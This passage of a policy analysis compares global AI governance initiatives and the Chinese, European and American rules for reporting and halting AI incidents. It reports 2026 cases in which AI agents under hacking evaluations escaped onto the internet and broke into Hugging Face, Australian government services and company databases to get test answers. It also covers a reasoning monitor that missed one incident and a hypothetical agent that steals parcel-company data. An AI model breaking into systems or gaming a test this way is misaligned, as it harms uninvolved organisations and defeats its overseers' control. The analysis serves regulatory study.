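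In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of views from a Central European think tank, Veronika Blablová says she thinks WAICO could make AI safer if it encouraged stricter tests of leading Chinese models. She cites studies in which some of these models were easier to trick into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones. Many WAICO members are likely to use the Chinese models, and few could test them thoroughly on their own.

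Even with such a programme, WAICO would have no direct contact with the American developers behind the best-known escapes of 2026. Because it covers only civilian AI, it would also be a poor place to discuss an agent that had entered a military network.

### The UN's panel and Dialogue

Nearly every country already has a seat at the UN, where the General Assembly set up two AI bodies in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess the evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss policy, held its first session in Geneva in July 2026, according to the Fudan University report *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026). Like WAICO, both bodies deal only with non-military AI.

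The panel published a preliminary report that month, aiming to weigh the evidence without undue optimism or pessimism. A shared account of the evidence could help governments that disagree about how likely loss of control is. But the panel cannot order a developer to hand over its test results, and Magliveras notes that neither body can produce binding law.

China supports both. In September 2025 its vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, said WAICO could complement them. That same month Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies at "centralized control and global governance of AI", as AI Safety in China reported. A bilateral arrangement such as the incident channel with China does not contradict that statement, which concerned control by international bodies.

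UN Secretary-General António Guterres has been more welcoming to China's plans. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he attended WAICO's signing and called it a "natural development" of an initiative Xi had proposed in 2023. Hárs notes that Guterres did not explicitly endorse the organisation.

On 23 November 2026 Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Independent oversight would go well beyond what WAICO or the two UN bodies offer. But the call is not binding, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so a successor would have to lead nearly all of the negotiations. American agreement looks unlikely, since Trump told foreign leaders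 on 19 November that he opposed robust regulation.

### The Paris Call

France took a different approach by bringing in companies as well as governments. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

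| Initiative | Who is in | Who is out | What it obliges | Shared warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | 38 founding members, including China, Russia and Brazil | U.S., EU countries, Japan, India | Dues and general cooperation, once in force | None planned |
| UN panel and Dialogue | 40 experts; governments | U.S. rejects global governance of AI | Nothing binding | None |
| Guterres's framework | Nobody yet | Not yet known | Nothing until countries agree on a text | Not yet known |
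| Paris Call | 6 countries and 10 companies | U.S., China, Google, Meta | Voluntary promises on testing and alerts | Promised, without a deadline |

The Paris Call is the smallest of the four but deals most directly with frontier risk. If one of OpenAI's agents escaped again, an alert could give French officials time to protect hospitals before the agent reached them. That would depend on whether OpenAI considered the escape serious and how soon it sent the alert. Similarly, the words "where appropriate" could allow a company to decide against an outside test of its newest model.

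Beijing would not be part of that exchange. Chinese officials could learn of the escape through the planned incident channel, if Washington used it, or from the news. None of the four initiatives yet gives the American and Chinese governments a shared way to send urgent warnings.

### China's case for WAICO

Chinese officials and scholars present WAICO as an answer to inequality. Yao argues that a few countries and companies control most of the chips, data and models, while poorer countries pay high prices and have little say over the rules. Yao adds that export controls and technology alliances make cooperation more expensive and leave smaller countries with fewer choices. The newspaper Economic Daily makes a similar case, citing fragmented governance and the under-representation of developing countries. When Xi warned against stretching the concept of national security in AI, he also objected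 to "placing one country's security over that of others", according to Xinhua.

Some of this is hard to dispute. American controls keep advanced chips from Chinese buyers, and Blablová mentions a brief period when foreigners needed American export licences to use Anthropic's models. A ministry that had built a public service on one of those models would have good reason to want an alternative that no foreign government could switch off.

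Open-weight models offer part of that independence. Yao describes a Malaysian company that runs AI infrastructure on DeepSeek's open models and Chinese chips. If relations with Beijing worsened, the company could keep its copy of the model, but it would still need a supplier of new chips and so could go from depending on one foreign power to depending on another.

China itself invokes national security broadly and has proposed export controls on AI, which weakens Xi's complaint. Beijing may sincerely want poorer countries to have better access to AI, but it does not object in general to withholding technology for security reasons.

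### Influence and sovereignty

Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, another contributor to the CEIAS collection, thinks Beijing wants to make its approach to AI seem normal. That approach centres on cyber sovereignty, the principle that each state may govern the internet and digital technology within its borders as it chooses. Critics fear that under this principle a government could order chatbots not to discuss a protest and dismiss foreign objections as interference.

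Caster thinks WAICO could have this effect without replacing the UN. It could train officials, coordinate research and help set standards, and its members could then promote Chinese methods elsewhere. For example, an official from Togo might learn China's registration standard on a course in Shanghai, then go home and write a rule requiring chatbots to be tested for subversion. Caster accepts that China's leadership in this field is still more an aspiration than a fact.

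Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, puts more weight on commerce. She argues that China wants its cheap open models to become the world's default and so weaken American companies. The strategy could hurt Chinese companies too, because they can hardly charge much for models that anyone can download. If she is right, many countries could adopt Chinese AI without a WAICO resolution.

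Hárs sees WAICO as part of a pattern in which China works through existing organisations where it has enough influence and builds its own where it does not, as it did with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. Yao reports that the BRICS leaders, including China's, rejected fragmentation and duplication in AI governance and wanted the UN at the centre, which makes WAICO harder for China to justify. China can reply that Article 3 commits WAICO to converging with the UN's work, though a separate organisation still makes some duplication likely.

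The United States also makes the sovereignty argument, with Kratsios defending a state's right to make its own AI rules without international control. The two governments differ mainly in what they might use that right to protect. Caster worries that China would use it to protect censorship, while the American position mostly protects companies from regulation. Either position could stop outsiders from inspecting a dangerous model.

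### How to tell the two readings apart

In the founding agreement, open membership, the lack of a Chinese veto and a chair chosen with regard to geographical balance fit China's account. The power to align technical standards and the seat in Shanghai fit the critics' account. Hárs found no mention of human rights in the public statements about WAICO beyond vague references to safe AI. But the foreign ministry says the agreement follows the purposes of the UN Charter, which include respect for human rights.

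Blablová's reading probably fits the evidence best so far. She sees WAICO mostly as a new home for projects that China already runs with individual countries, and as a possible source of support for Chinese positions at the UN. More courses and cheap models would not settle the dispute, because both sides expect them. These developments would be more informative:

| Subject | Would support China's account | Would support the critics |
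|---|---|---|
| Standards | Tests for dangerous capabilities, drawn from several countries | Copies of China's rules on political content |
| Suppliers | Help with buying AI from any country | Help tied to Chinese models and equipment |
| Votes | China loses some and accepts the result | Members never overrule Beijing on anything important |
| UN debates | Members vote as they did before | Members start backing China on state control of information |
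| Incidents | China warns members about faults in its own models | Members learn of the faults from the press |

The row on incidents matters most for frontier risk. Warning members about incidents would also be the easiest way for Beijing to answer its critics, since a warning about a faulty open model would help every member that had downloaded it. An earlier test could come when WAICO gets its third ratification, because China could then either wait for more members before the Council adopts its rules or settle them with only two other governments.

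## One incident under Chinese, European and American rules

No international body yet passes on urgent warnings about AI incidents, so what happens after an incident depends on national rules and on the developer. The escapes of 2026 are a good test of those rules because, in each case, an AI agent being evaluated entered the computers of an organisation that had no part in the evaluation.

### The escapes of 2026

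In mid-July Hugging Face announced that it had stopped an AI agent that had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible. GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype had been taking a test of hacking skills with some of their usual safeguards off. They found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers. They also got into accounts on four other services. OpenAI later said that it had never meant to release the prototype and had deactivated it.

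OpenAI had already seen models escaping from their test environment in late May and let the evaluation run, according to the description of its August report in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three cases. Someone had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet, so these models did not have to break out, although they were told it was not connected. In the most serious case, a model got into a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth case that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

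OpenAI also found that its models had entered two Australian government services while looking for answers to test questions. ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) gives most of the dates for those cases.

| Case | When it happened | Who was affected | When the developer found it | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | Outside organisations | August | Anthropic's later assessment |
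| Anthropic, first three cases | From April | Three organisations | 24 July | Anthropic, 30 July |
| OpenAI, Medicare statistics | June | An Australian health service | August | Australia's prime minister, 23 September |
| OpenAI, fire statistics | June | A parks service in New South Wales | During the same review | OpenAI, 2 October |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face and accounts on four other services | July | Hugging Face in mid-July, then OpenAI on 21 July |

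OpenAI told Australian officials about the Medicare case on 10 September, at least ten days after finding it. It apologised on 29 September for not telling them sooner, according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026).

### The same case in five places

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, engineers at an AI developer discover that an agent escaped from a test over the weekend and entered a parcel company's network. The agent copied staff passwords and the delivery records of 40,000 customers. Nobody has come to harm, and the parcel company has not noticed anything.

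The agent ran on an unreleased model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. The developer has annual revenue of $2 billion, sells older models to the public and, in the European version, has signed the Code of Practice. Each column below assumes both companies are in the jurisdiction it covers. The table uses the rules as of December 2026, plus New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027. A question mark means the answer is uncertain, for reasons given after the table.

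| Question | China | EU | U.S. federal | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the rules cover the test? | Only through ethics review (?) | Disputed (?) | Only if the developer volunteers | Partly, through duties on internal use | Probably much as in California (?) |
| Who must report, and to whom? | Perhaps the developer, to the provincial CAC (?) | Perhaps the developer, to the AI Office (?) | Nobody, under AI rules | Probably nobody (?) | Probably nobody (?) |
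| By when, if the duty applies? | 4 hours | Probably 5 days (?) | No deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who can order a halt? | The CAC in practice, on a weak legal basis (?) | Perhaps the Commission (?) | Nobody, under AI rules | Nobody, under SB 53 | Nobody, under the RAISE Act |
| Highest likely penalty | 2 million yuan, about $280,000 (?) | 3 per cent of turnover, about $60 million (?) | None specific to AI | $1 million per violation (?) | $1 million for a first violation (?) |
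| What must the public learn about the incident? | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | At most, an anonymous entry in a yearly summary | Probably nothing (?) |

In all five columns, it is uncertain whether the developer has to report. If every duty applied, the Chinese developer would have to report by 1 p.m. on Monday, the New York one by Thursday morning, the European one by Saturday and the Californian one by Tuesday 16 March.

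#### China

The generative AI measures do not apply, because the public cannot use the model. An ethics committee should have reviewed the project, and outside experts may have had to review it too if officials considered the agent highly autonomous and its failure dangerous to people. It is unclear whether officials would see a hacking test that way. The committee would also have reviewed only a plan, probably before anyone knew what the model could do.

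The CAC's incident measures are the most likely source of a duty to report. They cover software faults and human error as well as attacks, so officials could argue that the escape was an incident on the developer's own network. But the stolen data belonged to the parcel company, which is the more obvious party to report the incident and does not know that anything has happened. The leak also affected far fewer than the million people needed for it to count as "relatively large". Nobody would have to report it within four hours under the narrower of the two readings that lawyers have offered.

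The CAC can suspend a public service, but this case doesn't involve one. A Chinese company would almost certainly stop the test anyway if the CAC told it to, as the DiDi case suggests. The fine is doubtful because it requires a large data leak, and 40,000 records may not be enough.

#### The European Union

Under European rules, nearly every answer depends on whether the AI Act covers a test before release, and legal commentators disagree about that. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies cannot assume that a model they keep in-house falls outside the Act. Hennis (2026) doubts in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack.

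The Commission is acting as though the Act covers such tests. In its first requests for information, it asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). A court might still rule that the Act does not cover such tests.

Even if the Act applies, the deadline is uncertain. The Code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to property. A break-in at another company could count as either, or it might not count as a serious incident at all.

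The Commission's powers to restrict or recall a model are meant for models on the market. The Commission could demand better safeguards, but nobody has tested whether it could stop an experiment. A fine would also take time, because the company has the right to see the file and answer preliminary findings in writing. The procedural rules that give it these rights have been in force since August 2026 and are reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

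#### The United States

The federal column has no question marks because there is little federal law to interpret. The Super Intelligence Force would expect the developer to disclose the incident immediately, and NIST's voluntary practices cover incidents during training, but the developer could legally ignore both. Prosecutors would also struggle to bring a case, because the main computer crime statute generally requires intent.

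Zhang Ying (2026), in *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野*, a Chinese legal commentary, points out that a person who did what OpenAI's models did would have committed a series of crimes. Hugging Face worked with OpenAI on repairs and did not publicly try to hold it liable. A parcel company might instead sue for damages, regardless of the AI rules.

California's law covers unreleased models, through the risk summaries that developers must send the state. But the incident has injured nobody, so the developer would have to report it only if the model had deceived the developer in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

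Whether a model deceived anyone can be very hard to establish in 15 days. In July, Anthropic reported that its models had attacked real systems because they believed these were part of a simulation. After months of further work, it concluded that their reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite plenty of evidence against it. For one model, Claude Mythos 5, studies of its internal workings gave weak evidence that some of its statements did not match its internal state. Anthropic did not call this deception and found no attempt to hide evidence. The 15 days after Anthropic found the cases ended on 8 August, so a lawyer deciding by then whether the model had deceived anyone would have had to rely on an account that the company later revised.

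The Californian developer could still face a fine if it had broken its own safety framework, for example by leaving a test connected to the internet after promising to isolate it. From 2027, California publishes an anonymized yearly summary of reported incidents. New York's definitions are close to California's, but its law would be only two months old, so its new office would hardly have had time to explain how it interprets them.

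### If the model is already a public service

Now suppose the model has been on sale since January. A customer asks an agent to compare parcel prices, and the agent breaks into the parcel company's network to get them.

This makes the biggest difference in Europe, where the research exemption no longer applies because the model is on the market. The Commission can demand access to the model, restrict it or order a recall, and a fine of about $60 million becomes a real possibility. The developer can still argue that the incident was not serious enough to report.

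In China, too, the regulator clearly has the power to halt the service. The developer will have filed it with the CAC before launch, and the CAC can suspend it and demand an explanation of the algorithm. It remains unclear whether the developer must report the incident, because the reporting duty in the generative AI measures covers illegal content, not break-ins. The tests before launch would probably not have revealed the problem either.

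The outcome under American rules hardly changes. In California the developer would have published a report on the model at launch, so the public could check what it had claimed. The Federal Trade Commission might have a case if the company had advertised that its agents could not leave their own workspace. But an agent's open break-in to a network still does not meet the state definitions of a reportable incident.

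### If anyone can download the weights

In the last version, the developer published the model's weights in January. A stranger downloaded them, removed the safeguards and ran an agent on rented computers, and that agent entered the parcel company's network.

No regulator can now stop the agent by giving the developer an order, because the developer has no control over the stranger's copy. The police would instead have to find the stranger or the company that rented out the computers.

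The reporting duties also become weaker, because the developer may learn of the attack from the news or not at all. China's generative AI measures would not cover the stranger, who offers no service to anyone, or a developer that had only published the weights.

Of the three jurisdictions, only Europe clearly applies stricter rules to a model once its weights are published. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) distinguishes the Act's exceptions for scientific research, product-oriented research and open source. A company that has published a model as part of its business can no longer rely on the exception for product-oriented research, and the main safety duties still apply to an open-source model with systemic risk. The developer would therefore have had to assess the risk of this kind of misuse before publishing. An assessment at that stage is much more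 useful than a later recall order, because the developer can still withhold the weights.

American federal policy encourages open weights and sets no conditions on releasing them. In California and New York, the developer would have had to follow its own framework when it decided to release the weights. It is unclear whether a developer can "lose control" of a model it deliberately released, but the question would matter only if the attack had killed or injured someone.

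### What brings a developer under the rules

The five columns differ partly because the rules use different criteria to determine when they apply. Chinese registration depends mostly on public use. European safety duties depend on capability, measured mainly by computing power, while the state laws depend on computing power and revenue. The federal scheme is based on a model's hacking ability, but it is voluntary.

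The same rules would treat two other companies differently. The first is a start-up with $300 million in revenue and the world's best hacking model, which only its own staff can use. It would have no duties to the CAC, would avoid the main duties in California and New York, and could dispute the European ones. The second has a mediocre chatbot and ten million Chinese users. It poses less frontier risk than the start-up but would need a CAC filing, though it might never be contacted by the other regulators.

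The official checks are also badly timed for an escape during testing. China reviews a service before launch, and the European developer submits its report before placing the model on the market, but the parcel company's data had left its network before either check. The American state laws mostly require an incident report after an injury, so this incident may never require one.

### Nobody has to tell the victim

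All of the reporting deadlines depend on the developer noticing the incident. The first of the three cases Anthropic found on 24 July dates from April, and the fourth, from January, went unnoticed for about seven months. A four-hour deadline would not have shortened those delays. Anthropic then acted fairly quickly, starting to notify the affected organisations on the third day and the public on the sixth. OpenAI took longer in the case of Australia.

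A duty to keep and search test records would probably have helped more than a shorter deadline. Anthropic's search was voluntary, prompted by another company's recent public embarrassment. The first two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions and might never have found out without that search.

None of the AI rules clearly requires the developer to tell the parcel company, which urgently needs to change its passwords. Older data protection laws do not fill this gap well, because they usually require the organisation that held the data to report a leak, which it can't do if it doesn't know about the leak.

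The public depends even more on what companies choose to disclose. Chinese readers could learn of Anthropic's first three cases the next day from Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026), but only because Anthropic had published them. According to *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026), OpenAI did not disclose for weeks that its agents had taken over a German wiki.

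There is a reasonable case for some delay, since publishing the details at once could help other attackers before the victim has fixed the vulnerability. That justifies waiting days or weeks to tell the public, but not waiting to tell the victim.

### Who stopped the tests, and who checked

Companies ordered the best-documented halts of 2026, and no government appears to have required them. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records. It resumed outside testing about a month later with new safeguards, according to The News International's *Anthropic resumes external AI model testing after security breach incidents* (2026). OpenAI shut down its prototype.

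This is some evidence that a company will stop when it is under public scrutiny and the sacrifice is small. Pausing a test is a much smaller sacrifice than abandoning a training run a month before a rival's launch, and OpenAI had let its evaluation continue in May, when the warning signs were not yet public. State powers would matter most when stopping requires a large sacrifice or the public doesn't know about the warning signs. China could probably act fastest, though partly because a company would not want to challenge the CAC's legal basis for acting.

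The outside checks were also largely voluntary. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. Anthropic gave METR access to records and staff for an initial eight weeks, and said METR could have as long as it needed. These were serious arrangements, but each company chose its own investigators and agreed the terms with them.

Europe has the best legal basis for more independent review. The European Commission can appoint its own experts, and it called a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents. Illinois will require yearly outside audits from 2028, though the developer will presumably still hire the auditor. In China, the ethics committee usually belongs to the organisation it reviews.

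Independent checks matter because a first report can be honest and still wrong. In July, Anthropic described its cases as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. Its later assessment found two kinds of misalignment, biased reasoning and recklessness. A regulator who had closed the case in August would have concluded that better network settings would solve the problem. The Chinese and European reporting rules both sensibly require a fuller account later, but the Chinese one is due after 30 days, and Anthropic needed longer than that to reach its later findings.

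### What the planned AI law would have to change

The planned AI law would have to cover development and testing, as well as public services, to remove the first question mark in the Chinese column. Zhang Ying expects regulators to create a category of "quasi-provider" (准提供者) for companies whose models are still in training or testing. The law could apply this category to any developer whose model exceeds a threshold for computing power or dangerous capabilities. The NDRC's promise of standards for the "whole life cycle" of AI suggests that the rules may cover development and testing. But the 2024 Scholars' Proposal exempts scientific research, and the developer in the example would certainly claim that exemption. Limiting the exemption to models below the threshold would solve most of the problem.

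The law would also need to define an incident to include an AI system entering someone else's computers without permission, even if it does no damage. The developer should have to report the intrusion to one named office and warn the victim. China's four-hour deadline would be reasonable for a two-line message giving the time and the addresses involved. Such a duty would need firmer wording than the NDRC used in November.

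The law should include the power to stop a test or isolate a model, along with a right to inspect the records. Without that, officials could still get a company to comply by telephoning it, but the company would have no written order to appeal against and other developers would learn nothing from the case. The state would also have to limit how long a halt could last, or companies might hide their problems to avoid one.

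A duty to monitor tests would be harder to write well. Anthropic found that one type of automated monitor, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. A Chinese developer could comply with a vaguely worded law by installing the same kind of monitor and still miss the same kind of escape. The law might do better to require companies to test their monitors against known cases. It could also require two layers of isolation between a test and the internet, which Zhang Ying already recommends to Chinese developers.

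The fine would need to be larger to deter a frontier developer. Both early scholars' drafts would allow fines of 4 or 5 per cent of annual revenue, or $80 million to $100 million in this example, compared with $280,000 at present. For open-weight models, however, testing for dangerous abilities before publication matters more than fines afterwards. The law would have to require that testing even if the company never offered a public chatbot.

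The last row of the table may be the hardest to change. A yearly summary without company names, as in California, would reveal few secrets and show other developers which kinds of test go wrong. The CAC already publishes a list of every generative AI service it approves, so it has the means to publish such a summary, but it has never published the services it rejected.
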